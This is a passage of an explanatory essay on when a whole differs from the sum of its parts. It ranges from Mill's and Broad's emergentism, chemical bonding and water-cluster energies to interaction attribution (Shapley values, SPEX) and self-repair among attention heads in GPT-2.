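Wimsatt makes the stronger claim that salt water takes up less space than the water did alone. That is true of a few salts, such as magnesium sulphate in dilute solution, but not of table salt. Dissolving 58 grams of table salt in plenty of water adds about 17 cubic centimetres to the water's volume, whereas the crystals took up 27.

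An aggregate need not be a sum. In an idealised chain of amplifiers with no limits on their output, the total amplification is the product of the separate amplifications, and Wimsatt counts it as meeting all four conditions for an aggregate. Engineers measure amplification in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the separate amplifications add. Even this ideal case relies on the amplifiers being connected in a single line. If some are side by side, swapping two of them can change the total.

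Wimsatt thinks that most apparent aggregates depend on unexamined assumptions like this one. People also look for ways to divide a system that make its parts behave simply, then come to regard those parts as the natural ones. His example is how often each combination of genes turns up in eggs and sperm. Moving a gene to another chromosome changes these frequencies, because genes on the same chromosome tend to travel together, but rearranging whole chromosomes does not change them. The property therefore passes the swapping test when the parts are chromosomes but not when they are genes.

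A property that fails these conditions can still be derived from the parts. An electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a source of voltage, none of which oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate its frequency from the properties of the parts and the circuit diagram, which in Mill's terms is a collocation. Wimsatt calls such properties *emergent* because they depend on how the parts are organised, and he had already argued in *Aggregativity* (1997) that emergence in this sense is compatible with explaining a whole from its parts.

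### The number of combinations

If each of *n* parts can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten parts have 1,024 and twenty have about a million.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds to measure the effect of removing one set of attention heads from a model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, testing every combination of 20 heads would take three weeks, and 30 heads would take 58 years. They studied 96 heads at a time, and testing every combination of those would take about 4 × 10²¹ years.

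One way to reduce the work is to ignore interactions among more than two parts. The 96 heads form only 4,560 pairs, which would take a little over two hours to test, while sets of five would take more than three years. Whether it is safe to stop at pairs depends on the system. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines this for features found in language models by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. The paper measures how much of the variation in a model's behaviour comes from interactions above a chosen size. Adding pairs to the single effects improved the ranking of untested combinations in all 18 settings.

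Measurement error is a further obstacle, because calculating an interaction among *k* parts from the formula requires combining 2^*k* measurements, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical error in a ten-part interaction is 32 times the error in one measurement. Errors this large could easily hide a real ten-part interaction, and they could also produce a large calculated one where none exists.

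### Dividing the interactions among the parts

People often want one number per part instead of a long list of interactions. In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Each member receives its *Shapley value*, which is the average amount it adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

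In the two-cause example, A adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. B adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the whole rise from 10 to 60. Averaging over the orders is equivalent to splitting every interaction equally among the parts involved. With three causes, A's value is the 10 it adds alone, plus half of the 20 from its interaction with B, plus a third of the 15 from the three-way interaction, which makes 25. B's value is 35 and C's is 10.

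Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of requirements, such as giving equal shares to interchangeable members and nothing to a member who never adds anything. These requirements are sensible for dividing money, but splitting an interaction equally is a convention and does not show how A and B work together.

Systems with and without interaction can have the same Shapley values. A second system, with outcomes of 10, 30, 40 and 60, has no interaction, yet its Shapley values are also 20 and 30. Someone who knew only the values could not tell whether A alone would bring the outcome to 20 or to 30. In "exclusive or", each input adds 1 if it comes first and takes away 1 if it comes second. Both therefore have a Shapley value of zero, the same as an input that does nothing, although changing either one always changes the outcome.

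Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credited both "never" and "fails" with the positive verdict. But "fails" is favourable only because it follows "never", without which the sentence would be a complaint.

They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues' method found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was answering the familiar puzzle instead of the one it was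 given. The four-word interaction fits that explanation much better than the separate scores do, but it comes from a single prompt. Rewriting the story without those words would test the explanation more directly.

### Finding a few large interactions

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, can handle inputs of about 1,000 words because it assumes that only a few interactions are large. It hides different sets of words from the model and records how the output changes. The sets come from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the list of words in an important interaction. For a text of 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five words, although there are about 75 million possible sets of five.

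That is still expensive for a large model. Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to need fewer runs:

1. Hide random sets of words and record the model's output each time.
2. Train a set of *decision trees* to predict the output from which words are visible. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "never" is visible and then whether "fails" is, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
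3. Convert the trees into an exact list of interactions and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate the sizes of those interactions from the recorded outputs.

Both methods measure each effect relative to the average over all combinations, whereas the Möbius formula starts with every word absent. In the two-cause example, the average outcome is 30. A raises the outcome by 10 when present and lowers it by 10 when absent, and B raises or lowers it by 15 in the same way. The interaction adds 5 when A and B are both present or both absent, and subtracts 5 otherwise. With both present, the outcome is 30 + 10 + 15 + 5 = 60, where the Möbius formula gave 10 + 10 + 20 + 20. Mathematicians call this version a *Fourier transform*. Kang and colleagues chose it because it does not magnify small measurement errors.

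Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two sets of questions about written passages, and captioned images. They measured how much of the variation in the model's output ProxySPEX could predict when new random sets of words or image patches were hidden. It did roughly 15 to 25% better than a method that adds up a single weight for each part. It matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs, and about 200 terms were enough. Shapley values from SHAP do worse on this test than predicting the average output every time, though they were not designed for it.

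The parts can also be attention heads or the pictures used to train an image classifier. Butler and colleagues studied pictures using 300,000 models that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures. Near-duplicates had less influence together than the sum of their separate influences. Some pictures of different kinds of object had more influence together than that sum, perhaps because a classifier needs both pictures to learn the boundary between the two kinds.

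The evidence that large interactions are rare is encouraging but incomplete. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3 to 5% of interactions reproduced a model's outputs on masked inputs with very little error. For ten words, 3% is about 30 interactions, but for 100 words it would be more than 10²⁸, so even a small percentage can be too many to handle in a long text. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds that a small share of interactions dominates in a range of models with up to 14 billion weights, and gives conditions under which this must happen. One condition, that the network does not rely on interactions among very many words, assumes much of what a sceptic would want proved.

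On one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators had only marked which text was relevant and had not judged how the pieces combined, so the match supports the choice of sentences more than the claim that they interact. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

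ProxySPEX also assumes that a large interaction among several words usually comes with large effects for smaller groups of the same words. The decision trees depend on this because they choose one question at a time, and the first question has to improve the prediction on its own. Butler and colleagues found that when they dropped one word from a large interaction, the remaining group was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. However, they measured this only on interactions that SPEX had recovered, so the figure leaves out any that SPEX missed, which might not fit the assumption. In a simulation with ten large five-part interactions and no smaller ones, the trees performed poorly.

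The earlier task of tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s has this structure, because the answer depends on every digit. When the baseline is the average, the only interaction involves all the digits, and no smaller group has any effect that a decision tree could start from. When the baseline is a string of 0s, every group of digits has an interaction, and its size doubles with each digit added to the group. The choice of baseline can therefore affect even whether a network has few interactions or many.

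## Chemical compounds: a whole that is not the sum of its parts

Chemistry was Mill's main exception to the rule that causes add. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds fires, but water puts most fires out. In his chapter on the composition of causes, Mill wrote that "not a trace" of the properties of either gas can be observed in water. Sugar of lead, a sweet salt, also doesn't taste like a mixture of lead and acetic acid. Two forces pushing a body each still act according to their own laws, but Mill thought that when two substances combine chemically, most of their old laws "cease altogether" and are replaced by new ones, which he called heteropathic laws.

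Mill concluded that mechanics, unlike chemistry, is a deductive science. An engineer can calculate the effect of forces that nobody has combined before, but a chemist of Mill's time had to mix the substances and observe the result. Living bodies seemed to him even harder to predict from their parts. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar materials, and he argued that nobody could predict from their properties that it would be able to taste, because a conclusion cannot contain an elementary fact that was missing from the premises.

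That argument is weaker for water's being liquid than for the tongue's ability to taste. Whether a substance is liquid depends on how its particles move and hold together, so "water is liquid" could follow from premises about particles that never mention liquids. It is much harder to see how any statement about moving particles could imply an experience of taste.

Mill's qualifications make heteropathic laws less mysterious. Some of the ingredients' laws still hold, such as the one about weight, and a living body still obeys the laws of mechanics. The new laws can also add to one another. Mill therefore thought that the complicated facts of life might follow from a few simple laws of life, though he expected that nobody would deduce those laws from the laws of the ingredients.

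Mill also knew of rules that connect compounds with their elements. John Dalton had found that elements combine in fixed proportions. Water, for example, contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Claude Berthollet had found that two dissolved salts exchange partners whenever the exchange can produce something insoluble. A third rule was that substances with certain similarities in composition form crystals of the same shape. Mill hoped that chemists would discover more such "laws of the generation of laws" and that these would one day help make chemistry deductive.

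### What Broad's archangel could not deduce

The English philosopher C. D. Broad took seriously the possibility that no general rule of this kind exists. In *The mind and its place in nature*, Broad (1925) argued that to explain a whole we need to know both how the parts behave separately and how their separate behaviours combine, and that we can never infer the second from the first. Suppose one tap delivers five litres of water a minute and another delivers three. It does not follow that the two together deliver eight. They may share a pipe, so that each runs more slowly when the other is on. Or one may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when they mix.

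By this reasoning, even the rule that forces add had to come from experiment. It seems to follow from the separate forces only because it has worked for so many different bodies that people use it without noticing.

Broad knew of no comparable rule for chemistry. He accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, since anything with those elements in that arrangement has those properties. But as far as he knew, the law connecting the elements to the compound's properties was "unique and ultimate". It was neither an instance of a law about all compounds nor a combination of one law about silver compounds and another about chlorine compounds. Chemists could learn it only by studying silver chloride. By contrast, someone who had never seen a clock could predict what it would do from a description of its springs and wheels.

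Broad called a theory *emergent* if it holds that some property of a whole could not be deduced, even in principle, from the most complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. The claim is strong because it includes other wholes. On an emergent theory of common salt, someone who had studied sodium and chlorine in every other compound still could not work out what salt is like.

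He did not assert that chemistry is emergent in this sense, and he admitted that he could give no undisputed example of emergence. He compared two hypotheses by imagining a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the emergent theory of chemistry is true, the archangel cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. If the *mechanistic* theory is true, the archangel can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water.

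Even then, the archangel could not deduce the smell. He could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but he could not know that these changes would come with a smell, or what it would be like, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself. So the ammonia example concerns experience, and Broad meant it to hold even if everything else in chemistry is deducible. Mill had reached much the same conclusion, arguing that there are at least as many ultimate laws as kinds of sensation. Software can now predict roughly how people will describe the smell of an unfamiliar molecule, but only after training on people's descriptions of other smells, which is the kind of information Broad's archangel lacks.

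### The bond between two hydrogen atoms

Two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms stick together. Quantum mechanics describes electrons with a *wave function*, which assigns a number to each possible arrangement of them. The square of that number gives the arrangement's probability.

Each hydrogen atom has one electron. Write a(1) for the wave function of electron 1 around nucleus A, b(2) for that of electron 2 around nucleus B, and so on. If each electron simply stays with its own nucleus, the wave function is a(1)b(2), and the calculation gives a bond of only about 0.25 electronvolts. But electrons are indistinguishable, so the same arrangement with the electrons exchanged is equally good. Heitler and London added the two:

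ψ = a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2)

Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, squaring this gives:

ψ² = a(1)²b(2)² + b(1)²a(2)² + 2a(1)b(1)a(2)b(2)

The two squared terms are the probabilities for the separate assignments of electrons to nuclei. The remaining term, which belongs to neither assignment, makes the electrons more likely to be between the nuclei and raises the calculated bond strength to about 3.1 electronvolts. The measured strength is about 4.7. Squaring the sum of the wave functions produces this extra term, so the probabilities do not add as the wave functions do.

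The calculation also explains why hydrogen atoms form pairs and not triples. Electrons have a property called spin, which can take two values. Heitler and London's sum requires the two electrons to have opposite spins. If the spins are the same, a minus sign replaces the plus, and the atoms repel each other. A third atom's electron must have the same spin as one of the first two, so the third atom cannot join them in the same way. With this result, it began to seem possible to derive Dalton's fixed proportions from the properties of electrons.

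None of this uses a law about hydrogen molecules. The equation adds the energy of motion of each particle and the electrical energy of each of the six pairs formed by the two electrons and two nuclei. As with three bodies under gravity, the result is not a sum even though the forces add.

Heitler and London calculated only about two-thirds of the bond's strength, but more elaborate wave functions soon gave better results. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a value about 0.01% larger than the best measurement. Their method should never overestimate the strength of a bond, so the mismatch pointed to an error in the measurement. Gerhard Herzberg, who had helped make that measurement, measured the bond again and in 1970 published a result that agreed with the calculation.

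The same equation applies to silver chloride, with different charges and more particles, so the law Broad thought might be ultimate is a case of a more general one. But nobody can solve the equation exactly for silver chloride's 64 electrons. Chemists use approximations, and they often choose among them by checking which ones work on compounds already measured.

They also disagreed about how to interpret the mathematics. Valence-bond theory, which grew out of Heitler and London's work, starts from separate atoms, while molecular-orbital theory starts from electrons spread over the whole molecule. According to *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*, the physicist John Slater regarded the two as aids to understanding what quantum mechanics implies about molecules, not as rival explanations. With enough refinement, both methods approach the same energy, so a bond that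 has a single derivation from quantum mechanics can still have more than one good account of the intermediate steps.

### Why British emergentism declined

Historians of philosophy call the tradition from Mill to Broad *British emergentism*. In 1992 the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that the tradition contained no logical mistake. As he understood it, emergentists believed that matter exerts additional forces when its particles come together in certain arrangements. Such forces could have existed, but physicists explained chemical bonds without them, and in McLaughlin's view "advances in science, not philosophical criticism" undid the doctrine. Heitler and London's work supports his view, since it came soon after Broad's book and dealt with chemistry, which Broad thought offered the most plausible example of emergence.

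Hilbert and Sartenaer reject this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no evidence that people at the time thought quantum mechanics had refuted emergentism, and plenty of evidence that people thought it helped emergentism. The statesman Jan Smuts told British scientists in 1931 that the quantum and life both behave as wholes. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote in 1933 that biology had to take the existence of life as a starting point that nobody could explain.

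Meanwhile, philosophers were attacking emergentism on other grounds. In 1926 Stephen Pepper posed a dilemma: if the parts determine an emergent property, it seems to add nothing to them, and if they don't, it is something separate from them. Others complained that emergentists gave no reason to believe in emergence and told people to accept it without explanation, which frustrated philosophers who hoped to unify the sciences.

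Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case that McLaughlin was wrong about why people lost interest in emergentism. They deliberately do not address his other claim, that emergentism is false, and quantum mechanics could have removed Broad's best example whether or not anyone noticed. But that example was chemical, so extending the conclusion to life and minds requires a further argument. The conclusion also does not affect Broad's argument about the smell of ammonia.

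### How water molecules act on one another

Chemists can also treat whole water molecules as the parts and measure how far a group of them departs from the sum. They write the energy of a group as:

E = one-body terms + two-body terms + three-body terms + …

A one-body term is the energy needed to bend or stretch one molecule from its preferred shape. Two-body terms are the interaction energies within pairs, three-body terms are those within triples, and so on. All of these energies are measured relative to isolated molecules.

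Three water molecules are enough to show a departure from a simple sum. According to the benchmark energies collected in *An extensive assessment of the performance of pairwise and many-body interaction potentials* (Herman and Xantheas, 2023), separating a pair of water molecules takes 20.9 kilojoules per mole, and separating a ring of three takes 66.0. Three pairs at full strength would account for 62.6, and the pairs in a ring cannot all be at their best angle, so attraction within pairs can hardly explain the whole amount.

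For six molecules, the three-body terms can supply up to 30% of the energy, according to Medders, Babin and Paesani (2012), in *A critical assessment of two-body and three-body interactions in water*. They also cite a breakdown for a cluster of 21 molecules:

| Terms | Share of the interaction energy |
|---|---|
| Two-body | 75–80% |
| Three-body | 15–20% |
| Four-body and higher | under 5% |

*Making Many-Body Interactions Nearly Pairwise Additive* (2019) finds that counting only pairwise interactions in a cluster of 20 leaves out 132 of 845 kilojoules per mole, or about 16%.

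Most of the three-body energy comes from *polarisation*. A water molecule is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen end. When two molecules approach each other, the electric field of each shifts the other's electrons. This strengthens the charges at the ends of both molecules, so each pulls harder on a third. *Correlation effects and many-body interactions in water clusters* (Heßelmann, 2018) found that polarisation accounted for most of the many-body energy in clusters of up to 13 molecules. Herman and Xantheas calculated that the separation of charge in a molecule surrounded by others is 2.6 to 3.0 debye, compared with about 1.85 for a molecule on its own.

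Larger groups add very little. Heindel and Xantheas (2020), in *The many-body expansion for aqueous systems revisited*, concluded that the series for water ends at the four-body terms and that anything beyond them is an artefact of approximate calculations. *A Status Report on “Gold Standard” Machine-Learned Potentials for Water* puts the four-body share at no more than one percent. Twenty molecules can form about a million groups, but only 6,195 of these have four members or fewer. Medders and colleagues note that for some other systems the series converges slowly and oscillates, so the result for water does not apply to matter in general.

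### From small clusters to the liquid

Many simulations of water include only the interactions between pairs of molecules. To compensate for leaving out the effects of larger groups, their designers make each pair attract more strongly than two real molecules would, adjusting the strength until the simulated liquid has the right properties. Herman and Xantheas tested seven such models on clusters of water molecules. The models overestimated the attraction by 83 to 119% for two molecules, where there are no larger groups to compensate for, and by at least 13% for the larger clusters.

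A pairwise model of this kind is an empirical law in Mill's sense. It works in the middle of a liquid because its strengthened pair interactions account for a molecule's usual surroundings there, but it becomes unreliable where the surroundings change. Medders and colleagues expected problems at surfaces, in very narrow spaces and in clusters.

Researchers built the MB-pol model of water by fitting its two-body and three-body terms to accurate quantum calculations on pairs and triples of molecules, and used a simpler formula for polarisation to cover larger groups. Reddy, Straight and colleagues (2016), in *On the accuracy of the MB-pol many-body potential for water*, then tested it on more demanding cases. For clusters of six molecules, the total energy was never wrong by more than 3.5 kilojoules per mole. Two of the six-molecule structures, a prism and a cage, differ by only 1.2 kilojoules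 per mole, and the model gave a difference of 1.3 and correctly predicted which has the lower energy.

They also simulated 256 molecules of liquid water, and their arrangement agreed almost exactly with X-ray measurements from −5 to 95 °C. Predictions of some other properties were less accurate, especially in the cold, because the simulation treated the nuclei as ordinary moving particles, and hydrogen nuclei are light enough for quantum effects to matter.

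Because nobody had fitted the model to the liquid, *Aqueous Solution Chemistry In Silico and the Role of Data Driven Approaches* (2024) takes the model's success as evidence that interactions among a few nearby molecules largely determine how liquid water behaves. A more recent test concerns water's phase diagram, which shows whether the liquid or a particular form of ice is stable at each temperature and pressure. *Water Phase Diagram from a General-Purpose Atomic Cluster Expansion Potential* (2026) introduces a competing model but reports that a diagram based on MB-pol describes water better overall.

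The small errors accumulate. By Herman and Xantheas's figures, MB-pol's total for a cluster of 25 molecules is 3.7% too low. The newer model q-AQUA, which has its own four-body term, is within 0.1% for the same cluster, but part of that match may be luck, since its four-body terms were too large in the clusters that Herman and Xantheas examined term by term.

MB-pol also starts from intact water molecules. They can bend and stretch but not break apart, so the model cannot describe how water forms from hydrogen and oxygen. It derives the liquid's properties from the molecules, but explaining the molecules themselves requires quantum mechanics.

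### A whole can be derivable without being a sum

"Not the sum of its parts" can mean that adding the separate effects gives the wrong answer, or that no calculation from the parts could give the right one. Mill's heteropathic laws fit the first meaning, and Broad's emergent laws fit the second. The bond between two hydrogen atoms and the extra attraction among three water molecules fit only the first, because physicists and chemists have derived both from the parts.

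Addition does not guarantee a derivation either, as Broad's taps show. What counts as a sum can also change with the theory. Hilbert and Sartenaer quote the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who pointed out in 1952 that the thermal properties of a solid are sums of its parts' properties in quantum theory but not in classical theory.

A large interaction therefore shows only that we need to know how the parts act together, perhaps in groups of two or three. To show that a property cannot be derived, someone would have to know everything about the parts, calculate correctly, still get the wrong answer, and rule out every overlooked cause. Nobody has done this for a chemical compound. People who say that an ability "emerges" in a large language model may mean that it is not the sum of the parts' separate effects, or that it cannot be derived from the parts at all. Evidence for the first claim is much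 easier to find.

### Is a molecule's shape derived or assumed?

Broad thought that, if chemistry was mechanistic, his archangel would know "exactly what the microscopic structure of ammonia must be". Some chemists and philosophers doubt that quantum mechanics yields even this structure.

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, boils at 78 °C, while dimethyl ether boils at −24 °C. Both molecules consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, but the atoms are joined in a different order. To write the full quantum equation for a molecule, physicists list the energy of motion of each nucleus and electron and the electrical energy of every pair of these particles. Together these terms are called the *Hamiltonian*, which is the same for ethanol and dimethyl ether.

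In the 1970s the chemist Guy Woolley pointed out that the exact solutions do not look like molecules. The lowest-energy state of an isolated molecule has no preferred direction, so even hydrogen chloride, which chemists describe as having a positive and a negative end, has no such ends in that state. Identical nuclei are also interchangeable, so in an exact state of ethanol no particular hydrogen nucleus is attached to the oxygen, although chemists explain much of ethanol's behaviour by that attachment.

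To get a shape, chemists use an approximation that Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927:

1. Hold the nuclei still in some chosen arrangement, since they are thousands of times heavier than electrons.
2. Solve the equation for the electrons and record the energy.
3. Repeat this for other arrangements and look for those where any small change raises the energy. These are the stable structures.

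Woolley objected to treating the nuclei as fixed. Quantum mechanics does not allow a particle to have both an exact position and no motion, so in his view chemists assume the molecular structure and then recover it from their calculations.

The philosopher Robin Hendry used this to argue for emergence. Electrical forces are the same in all directions, he argued, so they cannot by themselves explain why a molecule is lopsided. Quantum chemistry's successes do not fill this gap, because nearly all of them come from calculations in which someone has already set the positions of the nuclei. No one has ruled out that the structure of the whole molecule constrains how its parts move, which is close to what Broad had in mind. Scerri (2024), a critic of Hendry's, agrees in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure* that structure cannot be strictly derived from quantum mechanics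 and that molecules like these two share a Hamiltonian.

Defenders of the derivation reply that the approximation assumes less than Woolley suggested, because it assumes that the nuclei have positions but not which ones. A chemist can start the three nuclei of water in almost any arrangement, and the lowest energy will still be at a bond angle of about 104 degrees. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are both energy minima in the same calculation, with ethanol about 50 kilojoules per mole lower. Which of the two a bottle contains depends on how the compound was made. In Mill's terms, the two compounds share their laws but differ in their collocation. This is why symmetrical laws often have asymmetrical results. The Sun pulls equally in all directions, but each planet orbits in one plane because of how it was already moving.

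Hendry can answer that a planet always has a position, while the nuclei in an exact quantum state do not. Friedrich Hund raised this difficulty in 1927 for molecules that come in left-handed and right-handed forms. The difficulty is to explain why chemists find molecules in one form or the other when the state of lowest energy is an equal combination of both.

The philosophers Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that the difficulty of deriving molecular shape from quantum mechanics is the *measurement problem*, the general question of why anything has a definite position when quantum mechanics describes it as a combination of several. The problem arises for tables as much as for molecules, so it gives no reason to think that chemistry has special laws. Collisions with surrounding molecules partly answer the question, because they quickly suppress any observable sign of the combination.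 But physicists still disagree about whether this is enough, and until they settle that, the derivation of molecular shape has a gap that belongs to physics in general.

In an ammonia molecule, the three hydrogens form a triangle, with the nitrogen to one side. The nitrogen can pass through to the other side and back, and in an isolated molecule it does so about 24 billion times a second. In the state of lowest energy, the nitrogen is on neither side in particular, so strictly there is no fact about which way the molecule points. Physicists can calculate both this state and the rate from the same equation. Many molecules that have left-handed and right-handed forms would take longer than the age of the universe to change from one to the other, so chemists can treat their shape as fixed.

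For a few very small systems, physicists can also solve the full equation without treating the nuclei as fixed. In 2011 Edit Mátyus and colleagues did this for three charged particles, two of them identical, and varied the masses. When the identical particles were light, like the two electrons in a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, they clustered around the third. When they were heavy, like two protons sharing one electron, they kept a definite distance from each other, as nuclei do in a molecule. So at least one feature of molecular structure, the distance between nuclei, follows from the full equation without anyone assuming it. Nobody can yet do the same for ethanol, and Hendry's proposal is hardest to exclude for molecules of that size and larger.

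## Where the parts of a language model add up and where they do not

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the network computes its logits from the total, so researchers can split a logit exactly into one contribution from each component. Astronomers can split the force on a planet into the pulls of the other bodies in the same way. But removing a component also changes what the later components do, much as removing a planet would change the orbits of the others. The logit can therefore change by far more or less than the component's contribution.

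### Splitting a logit into contributions

Suppose the stream holds two numbers instead of thousands. The embedding starts it at (0, 1), an attention head adds (4, 0) and an MLP layer adds (0, 2). The total is (4, 3). The network normalises this total before it computes the logits. In this simplified version, it divides both numbers by √(4² + 3²) = 5. If a token's column in the unembedding matrix is (10, 5), its logit is (4 × 10 + 3 × 5)/5 = 11.

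The same arithmetic works for each part separately. The embedding contributes (1 × 5)/5 = 1, the head contributes (4 × 10)/5 = 8, and the MLP layer contributes (2 × 5)/5 = 2. These add up to 11. The split would be just as exact with hundreds of components, however complicated the computation inside each.

The split depends on dividing every contribution by 5. Without the head, the stream is (0, 3), so the network divides by 3 and the logit is 15/3 = 5. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 6, although the head contributed 8. The embedding and the MLP layer put the same numbers into the stream as before, but these count for more because the network now divides them by 3 instead of 5. In a real network, a later MLP layer would usually change its output as well, because the head's output was part of its input.

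OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million weights and 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it tends to continue with "Mary", a behaviour that researchers have studied in unusual detail. The *margin* for the right name is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Nine early heads detect that one name occurs twice. Four *inhibition heads* pass this information on, which makes later heads attend less to the repeated name. Three *name movers* then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Two *negative name movers* make the right name less likely. The remaining eight are *backup name movers*, which Wang and colleagues noticed only after disabling the main ones.

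Gong and colleagues calculated contributions to the margin in the intact model, then set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and calculated them again:

| Source | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

"Everything else" is what remains of the margin after subtracting the heads, and it comes mainly from the MLP layers and embeddings. (The first column is out by 0.01 because of rounding.)

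In the intact model, the name movers contribute almost the whole margin. If the effect of removing them equaled their contribution, the margin without them would be about 0.05. When they were removed, the margin fell by only 0.28.

### How the network makes up the loss

The remaining weights are the same in both columns. The later heads computed their outputs from a different stream. Researchers call this *self-repair*, though nothing in the network detects a fault or tries to fix it.

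The backups account for only about half of the repair. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while that of the 133 other heads rose by 1.17. One of the others is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), a negative name mover. It repeatedly appeared in the top eight when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their contributions had risen.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found something similar with a different way of removing heads. Removing L10H7 raised the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.27 once the name movers were gone. So some of the repair probably comes from a head that stops pushing against the right name, rather than from a spare part taking over.

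To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The response is therefore a cause of the repair, though a smaller one than we might infer from the rise of 1.11. Contributions can also grow through normalisation alone, as in the example with two numbers, and other heads may respond when the backups cannot.

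Normalisation does not explain most of the backups' behaviour, however. Gong and colleagues repeated the removals with every normalisation step fixed at its original scale. When the name movers were removed, the backups' importance to the model's output still rose by about 80% as much as before. The average change in the other heads' importance, which had been about zero, became negative.

The response is also gradual. When the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average drop in performance from removing one backup grew steadily, from 0.05 with the name movers at full strength to 0.10 with them switched off.

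Removing the name movers is a difficult case for Mill's Method of Difference. If an effect remains without A, A may still have been producing it before, because the same effect can have more than one cause (the plurality of causes). Here the experiment itself introduces the other cause, since removing the name movers changes what the other heads do. Chemists had a similar worry about adding nitric oxide to butane.

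### Why tests on the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be undetectable as long as the part it backs up is working. Let *p* be 1 if the main part is present and 0 if it is not, and let *b* be the same for the backup. Suppose the score is:

score = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With both parts present, the score is 1. Removing either one leaves it at 1, and removing both brings it to 0. In the intact model, *p* is 1, so the term containing *b* is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup therefore has no effect, and neither does changing it slightly. Faster methods based on gradients estimate the effect of such a small change. A component with no function would give the same results as the backup in both tests.

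The solution is to remove the main part first and then test everything else. Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, measures the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and in the model without the name movers, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grew. A head whose removal has an equally large effect in both cases does not rank high, because the subtraction cancels that effect.

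The new ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best standard method for scoring heads in the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The top eight heads in the new ranking included four of the eight known backups.

Some measurements of the intact model work much better than those standard scores. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with the size of the name movers' output succeeded 93% of the time. But when Gong and colleagues removed that ranking's top eight heads along with the name movers, the result was less like removing the known backups than when they used the new method's top eight.

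The ranking depended on which heads the researchers removed first. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, they picked those most like the name movers in depth, in how much removing them reduced the margin, and in how much it changed the model's output. When they removed these groups instead of the name movers, the success rate was about 40%, so the backups were not merely responding to any disturbance of that size.

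The test may have been too easy, since Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by disabling the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of likely backups using only the intact model, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and would copy it but contribute little. The new method ranked those heads above others 98% of the time, but the list had only five heads, and three were already on the original list.

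### The same head in two settings

Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed heads by activation patching instead of setting them to zero. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with a version that had the same wording but three different names, none of them repeated. They then measured each head's effect in both directions.

Copying the activation of L9H9, the strongest name mover, from the original prompt into a run on the other prompt raised the margin by 2.575. This is the head's *pure effect*. Replacing its activation in the original run with the one from the other prompt lowered the margin by only 0.294. The difference, −2.281, is the interaction between the head and everything that goes around it. Some other heads show the opposite pattern:

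| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Loss when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
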